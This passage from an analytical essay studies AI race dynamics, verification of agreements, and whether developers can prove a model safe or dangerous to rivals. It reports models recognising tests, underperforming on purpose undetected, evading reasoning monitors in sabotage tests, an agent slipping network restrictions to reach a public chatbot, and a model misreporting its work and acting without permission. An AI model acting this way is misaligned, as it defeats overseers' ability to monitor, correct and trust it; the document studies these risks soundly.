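Aarne and Petrie also ask whether an agreement that used these chips would last. They give each side a payoff of 1 for keeping the agreement, V for winning a race, and 0 for losing it or for a catastrophe. If r is the risk of catastrophe in a race and w is the chance that the first side to cheat would win, the agreement is stable if

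V × (1 − r) × w < 1

They think V could reasonably be 1.5 and r 10%. Cheating is then worthwhile only if it gives the cheater at least a 74% chance of winning. Fast detection should keep that chance well below 74%, because the other side would start racing almost immediately and the odds would stay close to even.

The result is very sensitive to V, the value of winning relative to the agreement. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, a 56% chance of winning is enough to justify cheating, so even a small head start could break the agreement. At that value, the risk of catastrophe would have to be about 33% to bring the chance of winning needed to justify cheating back to 75%. Aarne and Petrie also admit that most states would rather lose to a human rival than be destroyed by AI. Accounting for this preference can make racing more attractive.

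They conclude that chips that enforce the rules by refusing forbidden work carry a risk that verification alone avoids. A country that found a way around enforcement would be racing against rivals whose own chips still held them back. With verification alone, the rivals could respond as soon as they noticed. The disadvantage of verification alone is that everyone would have a large stock of unrestricted chips ready for a sudden race. Gan's growing compute creates the same danger.

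### What outsiders can and cannot see

Large data centres are the easiest part of a race to check from outside, because they take so much construction and electricity. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out that AI chips are also countable and come from few suppliers. A limit on the total number of chips in data centres would therefore need only good supply-chain tracking, according to Aarne and Petrie. In Gan's model, the window shrinks only because compute grows, so such a limit would also stop it from shrinking.

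It is much harder to find out what a data centre is *doing*. An inspector at a nuclear plant can measure how far someone has enriched the uranium, but Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out that computations "do not leave physical traces". Inspectors also know roughly how long a country would need to turn its uranium into a bomb, and can time their visits accordingly. There is no equally reliable estimate for AI. Gan's catch-up time is an attempt at one, but turning it into a timetable for inspections would require good measurements of both countries' research.

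Better algorithms are even harder to detect, because a few researchers can find one without building anything. Aarne and Petrie warn that developers could still make progress this way under limits on chips or on the size of training runs. A developer could also use its existing models to search for better algorithms, and from outside this might look like ordinary use. Evidence about how a developer uses its models internally has to come from people or equipment inside the developer. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators for this purpose.

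Bucknall and colleagues think that verification methods are one of the more suitable areas for rivals to research together. The United States and the Soviet Union did this during the Cold War, and their Joint Verification Experiment helped to advance arms control agreements.

A check that covers only the visible part of a race may not be good enough. Suppose half of racing rivals would build large new data centres, and the other half would improve their algorithms on chips they already had. A check that caught 90% of the first group and none of the second would miss 55% of all racers. If a developer was 40% sure that a rival was not racing, a pass would raise that to about 55%, slightly less than the 57% it needs. Rivals that knew what the inspectors were looking for would also have a reason to work on algorithms instead of building data centres, which would make a pass even weaker evidence.

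## Can a developer prove to a rival that a model is safe or dangerous?

An inspector who finds a data centre idle learns nothing about the models its owner has already built. To judge whether those models are safe, the inspector would need to know what they would do in situations that haven't come up yet.

Showing that a model is dangerous can be much simpler than showing that it is safe. Suppose testers tell a model to leave a file alone, and it copies the file anyway. If the same thing happens when someone else runs the test, the claim that the model always stays within such limits is false. Showing that the model is safe would mean covering every situation it may encounter, including those it treats as unobserved, and no set of tests can do that.

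Tests can still give an upper limit for how often a model is likely to fail. If a model cheated on one task in 1,000, it would have only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 test tasks without cheating. After 3,000 clean results, testers can be fairly confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. But a model with a rate just below that would still cheat almost 1,000 times a day if it did a million tasks a day. To rule out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence, testers would need three million clean results.

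This calculation also assumes that the model treats a test like any other task. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 60% chance that a model is aligned, a 20% chance that it is misaligned in a way that tests would expose, and a 20% chance that it is misaligned but behaves well whenever it recognises a test. A long run of clean results rules out the second possibility and raises the rival's confidence that the model is aligned to 75%. More tests of the same kind cannot raise it further, but a single failure that an aligned model would not have made reduces it to zero.

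### What a sceptical rival would ask for

The idea that AI developers should make claims outsiders can test owes a lot to Brundage, Avin and colleagues' *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report with 59 authors from companies, universities and research institutes. They call a claim verifiable if it is precise enough to be proved false and if evidence can make it more or less likely. They point out that people trust aircraft because of the laws, technology and institutions behind them, not because of the manufacturer's publicity. They wanted developers to be able to check whether competitors were cutting corners, and warned that claims nobody can verify could start or worsen a race to the bottom.

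A rival would want a stricter definition of "verifiable" than the one Brundage and colleagues use. Under their definition, "Our model is aligned" is verifiable because one bad failure could refute it, but that doesn't give a rival a way to confirm it. Brundage and colleagues accepted that some important claims can't be verified.

Their examples include translation software that handles private documents and a self-driving car that crashes. They noted that a model may behave differently in use than in testing, but they raised this as a difficulty for mathematical proofs, not because the model might have noticed the test. Developers in 2026 have to consider that a model might notice when it is being tested. Developers also publish far more about their models' behaviour than they did in 2020, and some let outsiders look at unreleased models.

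A rival would first want to know that nobody had staged the evidence. A developer could submit a better-behaved model than the one it uses, or train its model on the test questions. Alarming results can be faked too, because anyone can train a model to misbehave and publish what it did. A developer that had fallen behind would gain if it frightened the leader into slowing down. Brundage and colleagues recommended audit trails, records of how a system was developed and what it did. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI now recommends keeping agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can alter. Such storage would show that nobody had edited the transcripts afterwards, but not that they were complete or that the test was fair.

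The rival would also want to repeat the test, or have somebody it trusts repeat it. OpenAI and Anthropic briefly opened their models for joint safety testing, which OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* describes as an attempt to find blind spots in each company's own tests. Hostile states would find joint testing harder. Bucknall and colleagues warn that testing whether a model can help build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons involves sensitive information that could leak to the other side.

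Evidence of danger has a practical advantage over evidence of safety, because a rival can often repeat the test on its own model. If OpenAI published a scenario in which its model ignored a restriction, Anthropic could try the same scenario on its own model, Claude, without seeing anything inside OpenAI. But Anthropic would need access to OpenAI's model to confirm that it was aligned. Sharing limited knowledge of this kind has a Cold War precedent. Bucknall and colleagues recall that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information. A test scenario might be as easy to share, unless it also taught people how to misuse the model.

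Even a fair, repeatable test is of little use if it covers the wrong model. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it reported that the model was better aligned than its predecessor. Before the end of the month, it cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the new version was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and continued with tasks without asking for permission. A rival that had accepted the evidence for GPT-6 Astra would have needed new evidence for GPT-6.1 Astra within four weeks.

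### What tests of behaviour show

The most direct alignment evidence comes from giving a model tasks and watching what it does. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

This is good evidence that Astra behaved better than Sol on those tasks. A rival would still not know whether half of Sol's rate was low enough, and it would rely on OpenAI for the tasks, the flags and the count.

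Tests can also miss whole kinds of failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited internal trial of a model that could work on a problem for a long time. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of the model's whole course of action before restoring limited access. It could write the new tests only because it had already seen the failures.

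Test results are also harder to trust if a model can recognise that it is being tested. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI wants developers to track how often this happens and to set thresholds that would block further progress, which suggests the problem is not only theoretical. OpenAI also found that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. Although this doesn't show that Astra would do so unprompted, it makes a low score on a test of dangerous abilities weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

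### Reading the model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they act. This text can help show why a model behaved well. For example, a model told not to change a file might leave it alone because of the instruction or because it detected a test, and the chain of thought may show which. But the written reasoning may not include every reason for what the model did.

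OpenAI reported in September that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. Astra had more control over what it wrote and was less likely to include incriminating information. It could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. According to Gizmodo, Astra's safety documentation describes a "substantial decrease" in how well people could monitor its reasoning. In a 2025 paper, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, and his co-authors had already called monitoring a model's reasoning a "fragile" safeguard.

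These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, and it thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security rules overall. So Astra may well have been the safer model, but a sceptic had less chance of confirming that from its reasoning.

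Competition could make models' reasoning harder to follow. Astra uses "looped Transformers", a design in which the model passes its calculations through the same layers repeatedly. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed less by the effect on Astra than by the prospect that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on a common standard.

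If opaque designs perform better, a developer that keeps its model's reasoning readable gives up some capability. As with slowing down, it may be willing to do this only if its rivals do too. In its 30 November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI accepted that its models had become harder to monitor as they grew more capable. It proposed making monitorability the main condition for going beyond the first of several capability thresholds.

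### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also study the calculations inside a model, which is called interpretability. They might, for example, look for a pattern of activity that appears when the model states something that conflicts with other information it has. In principle, this is better evidence than behaviour or written reasoning because it depends less on what the model shows observers. But it can establish only whether a particular pattern is present. If researchers don't find the pattern they associate with deception, the model may be honest, or it may deceive in a way they haven't learned to recognise.

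A mathematical proof would remove doubt about a model's safety, but nobody is close to having one. Brundage and colleagues explained in 2020 that such a proof needs a precise mathematical description of the property being proved, and that real models were usually too large for the available methods. There is no such description of a model pursuing what its developers intend. Anthropic also considers a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world "probably infeasible".

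OpenAI said the Astra findings underlined the importance of *developing* ways to audit alignment that go beyond the chain of thought, which suggests that inspecting a model's internals can't yet replace the chain of thought. In November it brought in Goodfire, an interpretability company, to analyse its models during training. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that the assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers to use in making improvements, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

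That is a sensible use of the technique, but it is little help to a rival. To repeat the analysis, a rival would need the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so no developer would give a competitor the weights of its best model to prove it is safe.

### Putting the evidence together

None of this evidence is sufficient alone, so developers have begun to combine it in safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to older safety-critical industries. Brundage and colleagues describe a common form, used in aviation and nuclear power, that starts with a claim, supplies evidence and explains how the evidence supports the claim.

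Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's outside assessors, is examining four claims that illustrate such an argument. According to thezvi, the claims are that training did not encourage a model to subvert its developers' safeguards, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If a model could hide its reasoning, a record with no known attempts would be much less reassuring, because some attempts might have gone unnoticed. The second claim has a similar weakness if the model can recognise tests. So a safety case can appear to rest on four independent claims when one hidden ability would weaken several of them. The structure of a safety case at least makes this dependence visible, which a list of good test results would not.

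Anthropic says that a safety case should ideally end with a limit on the probability of catastrophe, which a rival could use directly when deciding whether to slow down. But Anthropic has offered only sketches of such arguments, and it expects that a full safety case could run to hundreds of pages. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because AI models develop new behaviour at each new level of capability. OpenAI's first guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, and not the model's later use inside or outside the company.

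A rival might not see all the evidence. Apollo will publish its conclusions, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for those conclusions. OpenAI can't do so merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how much a removal matters. Researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also complained that the assessors' access was too narrow.

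### How to dismiss evidence of danger

Danger evidence has its own weaknesses, and a developer that would rather keep racing has every reason to look for them.

One objection is that the test was contrived. This clearly applies to Astra's evasion of its monitors. OpenAI had told the model to evade them, so it was, in a sense, doing what its users wanted. The objection is fair against a claim that the model is plotting, but weaker against a claim only that the monitors can miss things, which the test did show.

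A failure in a contrived test is weaker evidence of danger the more often a harmless model would fail the same test. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain kind of model is dangerous, and that a dangerous one would fail a test 90% of the time. If a harmless model would fail only 10% of the time, a failure raises the sceptic's estimate to 79%. If the testers pushed so hard that a harmless model would fail 60% of the time, the estimate rises only to 39%. The sceptic and the testers could agree on every detail of what the model did and still disagree about how often a harmless model would fail.

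In September, an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The gap explains how the agent reached the chatbot but not why it went through, and a better-aligned agent might have stopped there. A sceptic could call the incident a network fault that engineers can fix by closing the gap, but that would address only part of the problem. OpenAI's guidelines address both parts by recommending stronger barriers around models, as well as training that doesn't reward models for exploiting loopholes.

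A rival can also decide that one careless developer is at fault. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, encouraged this view when the state sued OpenAI in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, he described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and blamed a culture at OpenAI that put growth and speed before safety. If he is right, another company might reasonably think that its own culture protects it. Amodei drew the opposite lesson from the attack.

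A rival could test this explanation by trying to reproduce the failure in its own models. If those models fail too, the rival can't blame the failure entirely on OpenAI's culture. If they pass, it has learned only about that particular failure, but a company that already trusts itself more than its competitors may be too quick to stop testing. The lawsuit also gives developers a reason to disclose less, because an honest incident report may become evidence in court.

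People can disagree about whether a failed test is evidence of danger. The Wall Street Journal presented the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra as one of the clearest signs yet that misbehaving agents could hold the industry back. Altman told CNBC that it was part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. Both descriptions fit the facts, but a rival that accepted Altman's would have no reason to slow down, because it would see a company declining to sell a poor product.

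Disclosures like these are more credible because they go against the developer's commercial interests. OpenAI gave up a planned release and admitted that its newest model was harder to monitor, neither of which helps it win customers. A rival should usually give such an admission more weight than a claim that a model is safe, but it might give it less if it suspected that the developer was ahead and wanted to frighten everyone else into stopping.

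### How much easier is danger to show?

It is easier to show that a model *can* do something harmful than to show that it can't. One failure that others can repeat is enough to prove that it can, and a rival may be able to check the result on its own. But a developer deciding whether to race needs to know how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be, and one failure is weak evidence of either.

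If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 tests, its true rate of misbehaviour is certainly above zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 40,000 to one in 180. Testers need many more results from realistic situations to narrow this range, and a model that recognises tests can distort these results just as it distorts evidence of safety.

Showing that a model could cause a catastrophe is harder still, because nobody can stage a permanent loss of human control for a rival to replicate. Testers can show an agent breaking a rule or escaping a restriction, but they must then argue that more capable models would do the same on a larger scale. In the base example, a developer that puts the danger from a lone racer at 30% would have to raise its estimate above 41% before it would slow down, even if its rival had already slowed. It could accept every incident report of 2026 as genuine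 and still put the danger at only about 35%.

How much the difference matters also depends on who has to prove what. An aircraft maker has to show that a new design is safe before anyone may fly in it, so if the evidence is inconclusive, the aircraft stays on the ground. In a race without such a rule, developers continue until somebody convinces them of the danger, so inconclusive evidence doesn't stop them. OpenAI's November proposal would move AI towards the aviation rule by requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. If every developer accepted this requirement, any developer that couldn't yet prove its model safe would have to wait.

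## Would proof that a model is aligned slow the race?

Nobody can yet prove that a model is aligned. If somebody could, and rivals accepted the proof but kept racing, even complete success in alignment research would not be enough on its own.

### A safety method that everyone has

Suppose researchers find a reliable way to make models safer and publish it, so that every developer can use it. In the base example, the risk of disaster falls from 5% to 1% if both developers slow, from 50% to 10% if one races, and from 60% to 15% if both race. The prize and the chances of winning stay the same.

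| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows | 49.5 each | Developer 18, rival 72 |
| Developer races | Developer 72, rival 18 | 42.5 each |

Each developer now gets a higher payoff from racing, whatever its rival does. Racing yields 72 rather than 49.5 if the rival slows, and 42.5 rather than 18 if the rival races. The assurance game has become a prisoner's dilemma, so both developers race.

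But this race does much less harm than the old one. The risk of disaster is 15% instead of 60%, so each developer's expected payoff is 42.5 instead of 20.

Whether the method makes the world safer depends on what the developers would have done without it. It cuts the risk from 60% to 15% if they would have raced, but raises it from 5% to 15% if they would have slowed together. On these numbers, it reduces the risk unless the chance of a joint slowdown was already at least 82%.

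A smaller improvement might not start a race. If the method only cut the danger from a lone racer to 40%, racing alone would be worth 48, still less than the 49.5 from slowing. A much larger improvement would make the question less urgent, because once the risk in a joint race fell below 5%, such a race would be safer than slowing was before the improvement.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models how much safety work might reduce risk without a slowdown. Three companies race from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. If every company had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, instead of 5%, the risk would fall to 53.6%. If they all followed a common limit on capability research instead, the race would take 69 months and the risk would be 4.1%.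 These figures are only illustrative, because the 75% is an assumption taken from a scenario. Safety audits also have a limited effect in this model, because a company that passes one still gains as much as before from speeding up.

### Does safer technology invite more risk?

A driver who puts on a seat belt may drive a little faster. This is called risk compensation: making an activity safer leads people to take more risks. The added risk usually offsets only part of the safety gain, but competition could make the effect worse.

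In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study two states that each want to be the first to use a powerful new technology. The states learn more about it over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better, if it has one. A state that has fully mastered the technology can use it without risk, but its rival may have won by then.

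In one example, losing is 30% as bad as a disaster, and one state starts ahead. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time a state tries it, both states can hold back at first and use only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. If that chance is below about 17%, both immediately deploy the most powerful version they have.

In the model, a research breakthrough that cut the risk per attempt from 25% to 15% would raise the chance of the race ending in disaster from about 4% to about 16%, assuming the states settle on the safest equilibrium available. Once both states are already using their most powerful versions, further safety improvements can only reduce that chance.

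Bitter enemies are more likely to be in that position already, so safety research is more likely to help them than to backfire. For milder rivals, Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share safety results until they add up to a large improvement. Researchers could also focus on making a weaker version safer, which would give states a reason to choose it.

Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version of a related model, is less worried. It agrees that competition can erode the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough, but considers an overall increase in risk "highly unlikely" in practice, because risk rises in its model only under restrictive assumptions about how safety improves and how the winner emerges.

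Part of the difference may come from the choices each model allows. The states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* have only a few versions to choose from, so a small improvement can cause a sudden jump in recklessness. A company that can adjust its speed little by little would probably cancel only part of the improvement by speeding up. The jump is more plausible if the choice is all or nothing, such as whether to stay in a joint slowdown.

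In all these models, people respond to the size of the risk. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested whether real people do. Paired participants chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. An unsafe choice moved a participant forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more right away. It also raised the chance of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

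The 60% and 90% groups made unsafe choices about equally often. In the main analysis of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so, and falling behind tended to encourage it. If developers behave like this, a safety improvement might not make them much more reckless, but it wouldn't make them more cautious. The experiment is a loose guide to how AI companies behave, because a setback hurt only the person who had taken the risk, and only if that person won or tied. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for the effect of the opponent's behaviour only after their original hypotheses had failed.

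### When only one developer has the proof

Unlike a published method, a proof about a particular model doesn't affect all developers alike. Suppose one developer in the base example proves that its model is aligned. If both developers slow, the risk of disaster is still 5%. The risk is also 5% if only the developer with the proof races, but it is 50% whenever the other developer races.

The proven developer now has little reason to hold back. If its rival slows, it gets 76 by racing and 47.5 by slowing. If its rival races, it gets 25 by racing and 10 by slowing. The other developer can predict this, and expects 19 from slowing (95% of 20) and 25 from racing (50% of 50). It therefore races too, which raises the risk from 5% to 50%.

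Each developer ends up with 25. Without the proof, both might have slowed and got 47.5 each. The proof was true and the rival believed it, but it removed the only equilibrium in which both developers slowed.

The other developer races because it expects to get only 20 of the 100 if it doesn't, however safe the winner's model is. Alignment evidence addresses only a rival's fear of the winner's errors, not its fear of the winner's power.

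Suppose the proven developer also promises to share its winnings with a rival that stands aside, so that the expected split is 65 to 35 instead of 80 to 20. Standing aside is now worth 95% of 35, or 33.25, which is more than the 25 from racing. The proven developer also gains, getting 61.75 instead of 25.

The more dangerous developer has stopped, and the risk of disaster is back to 5%. But this isn't a joint slowdown, because the developer whose model is proven aligned is still going as fast as it can.

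The rival should stand aside if it thinks the winner is likely enough to share. That chance must be at least 42% if a broken promise would leave the rival with the original 19, and about 75% if it would leave the rival with nothing, as a state might fear.

### Promising not to abuse a victory

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling". They mean restraint in how a country uses its AI, which it could promise while still developing AI at full speed. The aim is to give adversaries less reason to start a war before the United States gets too far ahead.

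A promise of this kind faces two unusual difficulties. Other countries can retaliate against the United States today, so its present behaviour may reveal little about what it would do once they couldn't. Its intentions may also change if a new government takes over or if the prospect of so much power changes its current leaders.

Patell and Guest show that a government can't prove it is peaceful by making a large sacrifice as a gesture of goodwill. Suppose the United States would lose 30 in a preventive war, and that dominating its rivals would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a peaceful one. A peaceful government would give up 20 to avoid the war, but an aggressive one would too, because it would still be 80 ahead after dominating its rivals. The aggressive government would give up as much as 130 to avoid the war and dominate its rivals, while the peaceful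 one would give up at most 30, so any sacrifice too large for the aggressive government is also too large for the peaceful one.

A penalty that applies only if the government breaks its promise is more likely to work. If trampling a rival meant losing 120, even the aggressive government would be better off keeping its promise. The rival could then rely on that promise even though it still couldn't tell which kind of government it faced.

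It is hard to find a penalty large enough to matter to a country with powerful AI. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country benefited, and foreign governments might no longer be able to punish the country at all. A financial penalty that looks enormous today could be trivial after rapid economic growth.

One of Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control. The United States could use the chips remotely as long as it kept its promise, and the host could seize or destroy them if it didn't. But the United States might be able to take them back by force, and Patell and Guest think it very unlikely to agree to this today.

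The United States could also remove its ability to trample a rival by training its AI systems to refuse to help, even on the government's orders. The rival would then want proof that the systems would refuse. Proof of ordinary alignment would not be enough, because a model that reliably does what its owner intends would be very useful to an aggressive owner.

That proof would be even harder to provide. The rival would have to know that the systems it had seen would refuse, that nobody had retrained them since, and that there were no others in a secret data centre. The systems would also have to refuse to help build a successor without the same limits. Patell and Guest warn that locking in a model's goals so firmly could be dangerous in itself, since people might need to correct them later.

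They are more optimistic about rivals that are *uncertain*. Suppose a government thinks being trampled would be ten times as bad as a preventive war, so it attacks only if the chance of being trampled is above 10%. It sees a 50% chance that powerful AI would give its owner a decisive advantage and stay under the owner's control, a 50% chance that the United States would get there first, and a 30% chance that the United States would then trample it. Multiplying these gives a 7.5% chance of being trampled, so the government doesn't attack.

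Proof of alignment could upset this balance. If it raised the chance of a decisive and controllable advantage from 50% to 80%, the total would rise to 12%, and the government would attack. To bring the total back below 10%, the United States would only have to persuade the government that the chance of abuse was below 25%, down from 30%. A modest promise could therefore be enough, although it would do little to reassure a rival that was already sure the United States intended to abuse its advantage.

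A company may not be able to make this promise on its own. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's capabilities as an extension of American state power. If Beijing still sees American companies this way, a promise from Anthropic or OpenAI would do little to reassure it unless Washington made one too. A contract to share profits would be easier to enforce between two companies in the same country, if antitrust law allowed it.

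### Sharing discoveries along the way

The leader could also share its discoveries during the race, rather than at the end. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary draft, analyses a deal in which the leader does this and the laggard stops its own research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it passes on one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

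The laggard gets a growing supply of tested technology without paying for the research. The leader can be sure of reaching "transformative" AI first. Both benefit from fewer accidents, because only one of them is trying out new technology.

Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail where sharing discoveries with it works. If the laggard takes a single large payment, it can spend the money on racing. If the leader pays in instalments, the laggard falls further behind each year, until it is no longer a threat and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the deal. Sharing discoveries keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a lasting reason to honour the deal.

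When the stakes of winning are high, a deal may require a moderate gap between the leader and the laggard. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the deal works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it would rather try to win, and if it is three or more behind, the leader would rather keep its discoveries to itself. Two evenly matched American companies might therefore be too close for such a deal.

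Neither side needs perfect monitoring. A laggard that researches in secret has to pay for the work and may cause an accident that reveals the research. For some parameter values in the model, the expense and risk are enough to deter the laggard even if the leader can't monitor it at all. Cheating is more tempting if transformative AI is close.

The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Stafford and Trager's main historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should stop nuclear weapons from spreading to other countries. Many of those countries objected to a permanent division between nuclear powers and everyone else. The two superpowers then added guarantees of access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine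 have them.

Other causes contributed to this, including nuclear powers' promises to defend their allies. Stafford and Trager also acknowledge evidence that countries that receive civilian nuclear help are *more* likely to seek weapons, although joining the treaty seems to reduce a country's chance of starting a weapons programme. The same danger would arise with AI, because a laggard that left the deal would keep everything it had learned.

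The deal also doesn't cover what happens after the race. The leader keeps its final discovery, and the laggard lives with the consequences of losing. If those include abuse by the winner, the laggard has a strong reason to refuse. A believable promise not to abuse victory should therefore help the sharing deal too. In the example, it could persuade a laggard that was only one discovery behind to stand aside, while the leader would still be afraid enough of losing to share.

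Sharing capability findings can also remove the reason to race. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, companies slow to the jointly best pace if they all publish their findings immediately, because none can then get ahead of the others. Real companies publish late and keep a lot private, and anything they published would also reach their foreign rivals.

### When silence gives a developer away

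If developers could prove that their models were aligned, rivals might suspect any developer that didn't. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) attributes the general argument to the economists Grossman and Milgrom, who reasoned that buyers assume the worst about a firm that doesn't disclose the quality of its product.

Suppose there are three developers, whose models carry risks of 5%, 20% and 50%. Outsiders know these figures but not which developer each belongs to. If nobody discloses anything, outsiders put each developer's risk at 25%, the average. The safest developer can do better by proving that its risk is 5%. The average for the other two then rises to 35%, so the second developer discloses that its risk is 20%. Everyone now knows that the last developer's risk is 50%, although it has disclosed nothing.

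This works only if the evidence is checkable, disclosure costs little, and outsiders know that every developer could disclose if it wanted to. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) notes that in practice, the process often stops before everyone has disclosed. Makers of healthy food tend to publish nutritional information voluntarily, while makers of unhealthy food often don't. AI companies can likewise choose what to include in their model cards, the documents that describe a model's abilities and limits.

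A developer may also have good reasons to withhold safety information. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), details of specific safeguards could help people get around them, and pressure to publish could discourage companies from examining their own practices closely.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that any given developer can't disclose its evidence for a reason unrelated to safety. Silence would then suggest a risk of about 31%, rather than the 50% it would suggest if every developer could disclose. The most dangerous developer could stay silent and be mistaken for one with a legitimate reason. An independent assessor that saw the evidence in private and published only its conclusion would remove some of the legitimate reasons for silence.

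Revealing information can also do harm. In an example from *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026), an AI system knows whether a defender is strong or weak and can prove it to a potential attacker. If the defender is strong, the AI will reveal this to keep the attacker away, so the attacker can infer from silence that the defender is weak. On average, the defender would be better off if the AI had committed in advance to revealing nothing.

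The argument also assumes that a developer gains when others think it is safe. This is usually true of customers and regulators, but may not be true of a rival. In the one-sided example, a developer with an aligned model gets 76 if it races while its rival is still holding back. If the developer first proves that its model is aligned, the rival realises that the developer is about to race and races too, and the developer gets only 25. The developer would do better to keep quiet, so the rival can't take its silence as a sign that the model is misaligned.

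A credible promise to share would raise the payoff for disclosing from 25 to 61.75, which is still less than the 76 for racing ahead before the rival finds out.

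## Would proof of danger slow the race more?

A developer that could prove its model aligned might do best to keep quiet about it. But it would have reason to share evidence of danger, because a developer that has become frightened of a technology wants its rivals to be frightened too.

Suppose testers show that racing is much more dangerous than the base example assumes. The risk of disaster is 80% if one developer races and 90% if both do, but still 5% if both slow down. The prize and the chances of winning stay the same.

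If the rival slows, the developer now gets 47.5 by slowing and 16 by racing. If the rival races, it gets 4 by slowing and 5 by racing. This is still an assurance game with the same two equilibria, but by slowing, the developer now risks losing 1 for the chance to gain 31.5, so its trust threshold falls from 57% to about 3%.

Checks on the rival then matter much less. In the base example, a developer that thought its rival had a one in ten chance of slowing needed an inspection that caught 92% of racers, but now it would slow without any inspection. With three rivals that decide independently, it would slow if each were at least about 31% likely to slow, instead of 83%.

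If the risk in a joint race is above 92%, the developer needs no trust at all. At 95%, for example, racing against a racing rival is worth 2.5 and staying out is worth 4, so slowing is better whatever the rival does. Even at 90%, a developer that cares about more than the prize may stay out. It should do so if it values disaster below −10, whereas in the base example it would have to value disaster below −100. (Both figures depend on the second racer adding ten percentage points to the risk.)

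As before, slowing is worthwhile only if racing adds enough to the risk. Suppose the risk is 70% even if both developers slow. Slowing together is then worth 15 to each, less than the 16 from racing alone, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. With these numbers, the change happens at a risk of 68%. Proof that nobody can build a certain kind of model safely at any speed is a poor argument for building it slowly, though it might be a good argument for never building it.

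### When only one developer believes it

Suppose one developer accepts the new evidence and its rival doesn't. The rival still puts the danger from a lone racer at 30%, like the sceptic in the earlier examples, so it races. If the convinced developer knows this, it expects 5 from racing and 4 from slowing, so it races too, even though it thinks disaster is 90% likely.

If a developer thinks a joint race carries a 95% risk, it stays out. This lowers the risk to 80%, but it also leaves the most advanced AI with the developer that took the evidence least seriously.

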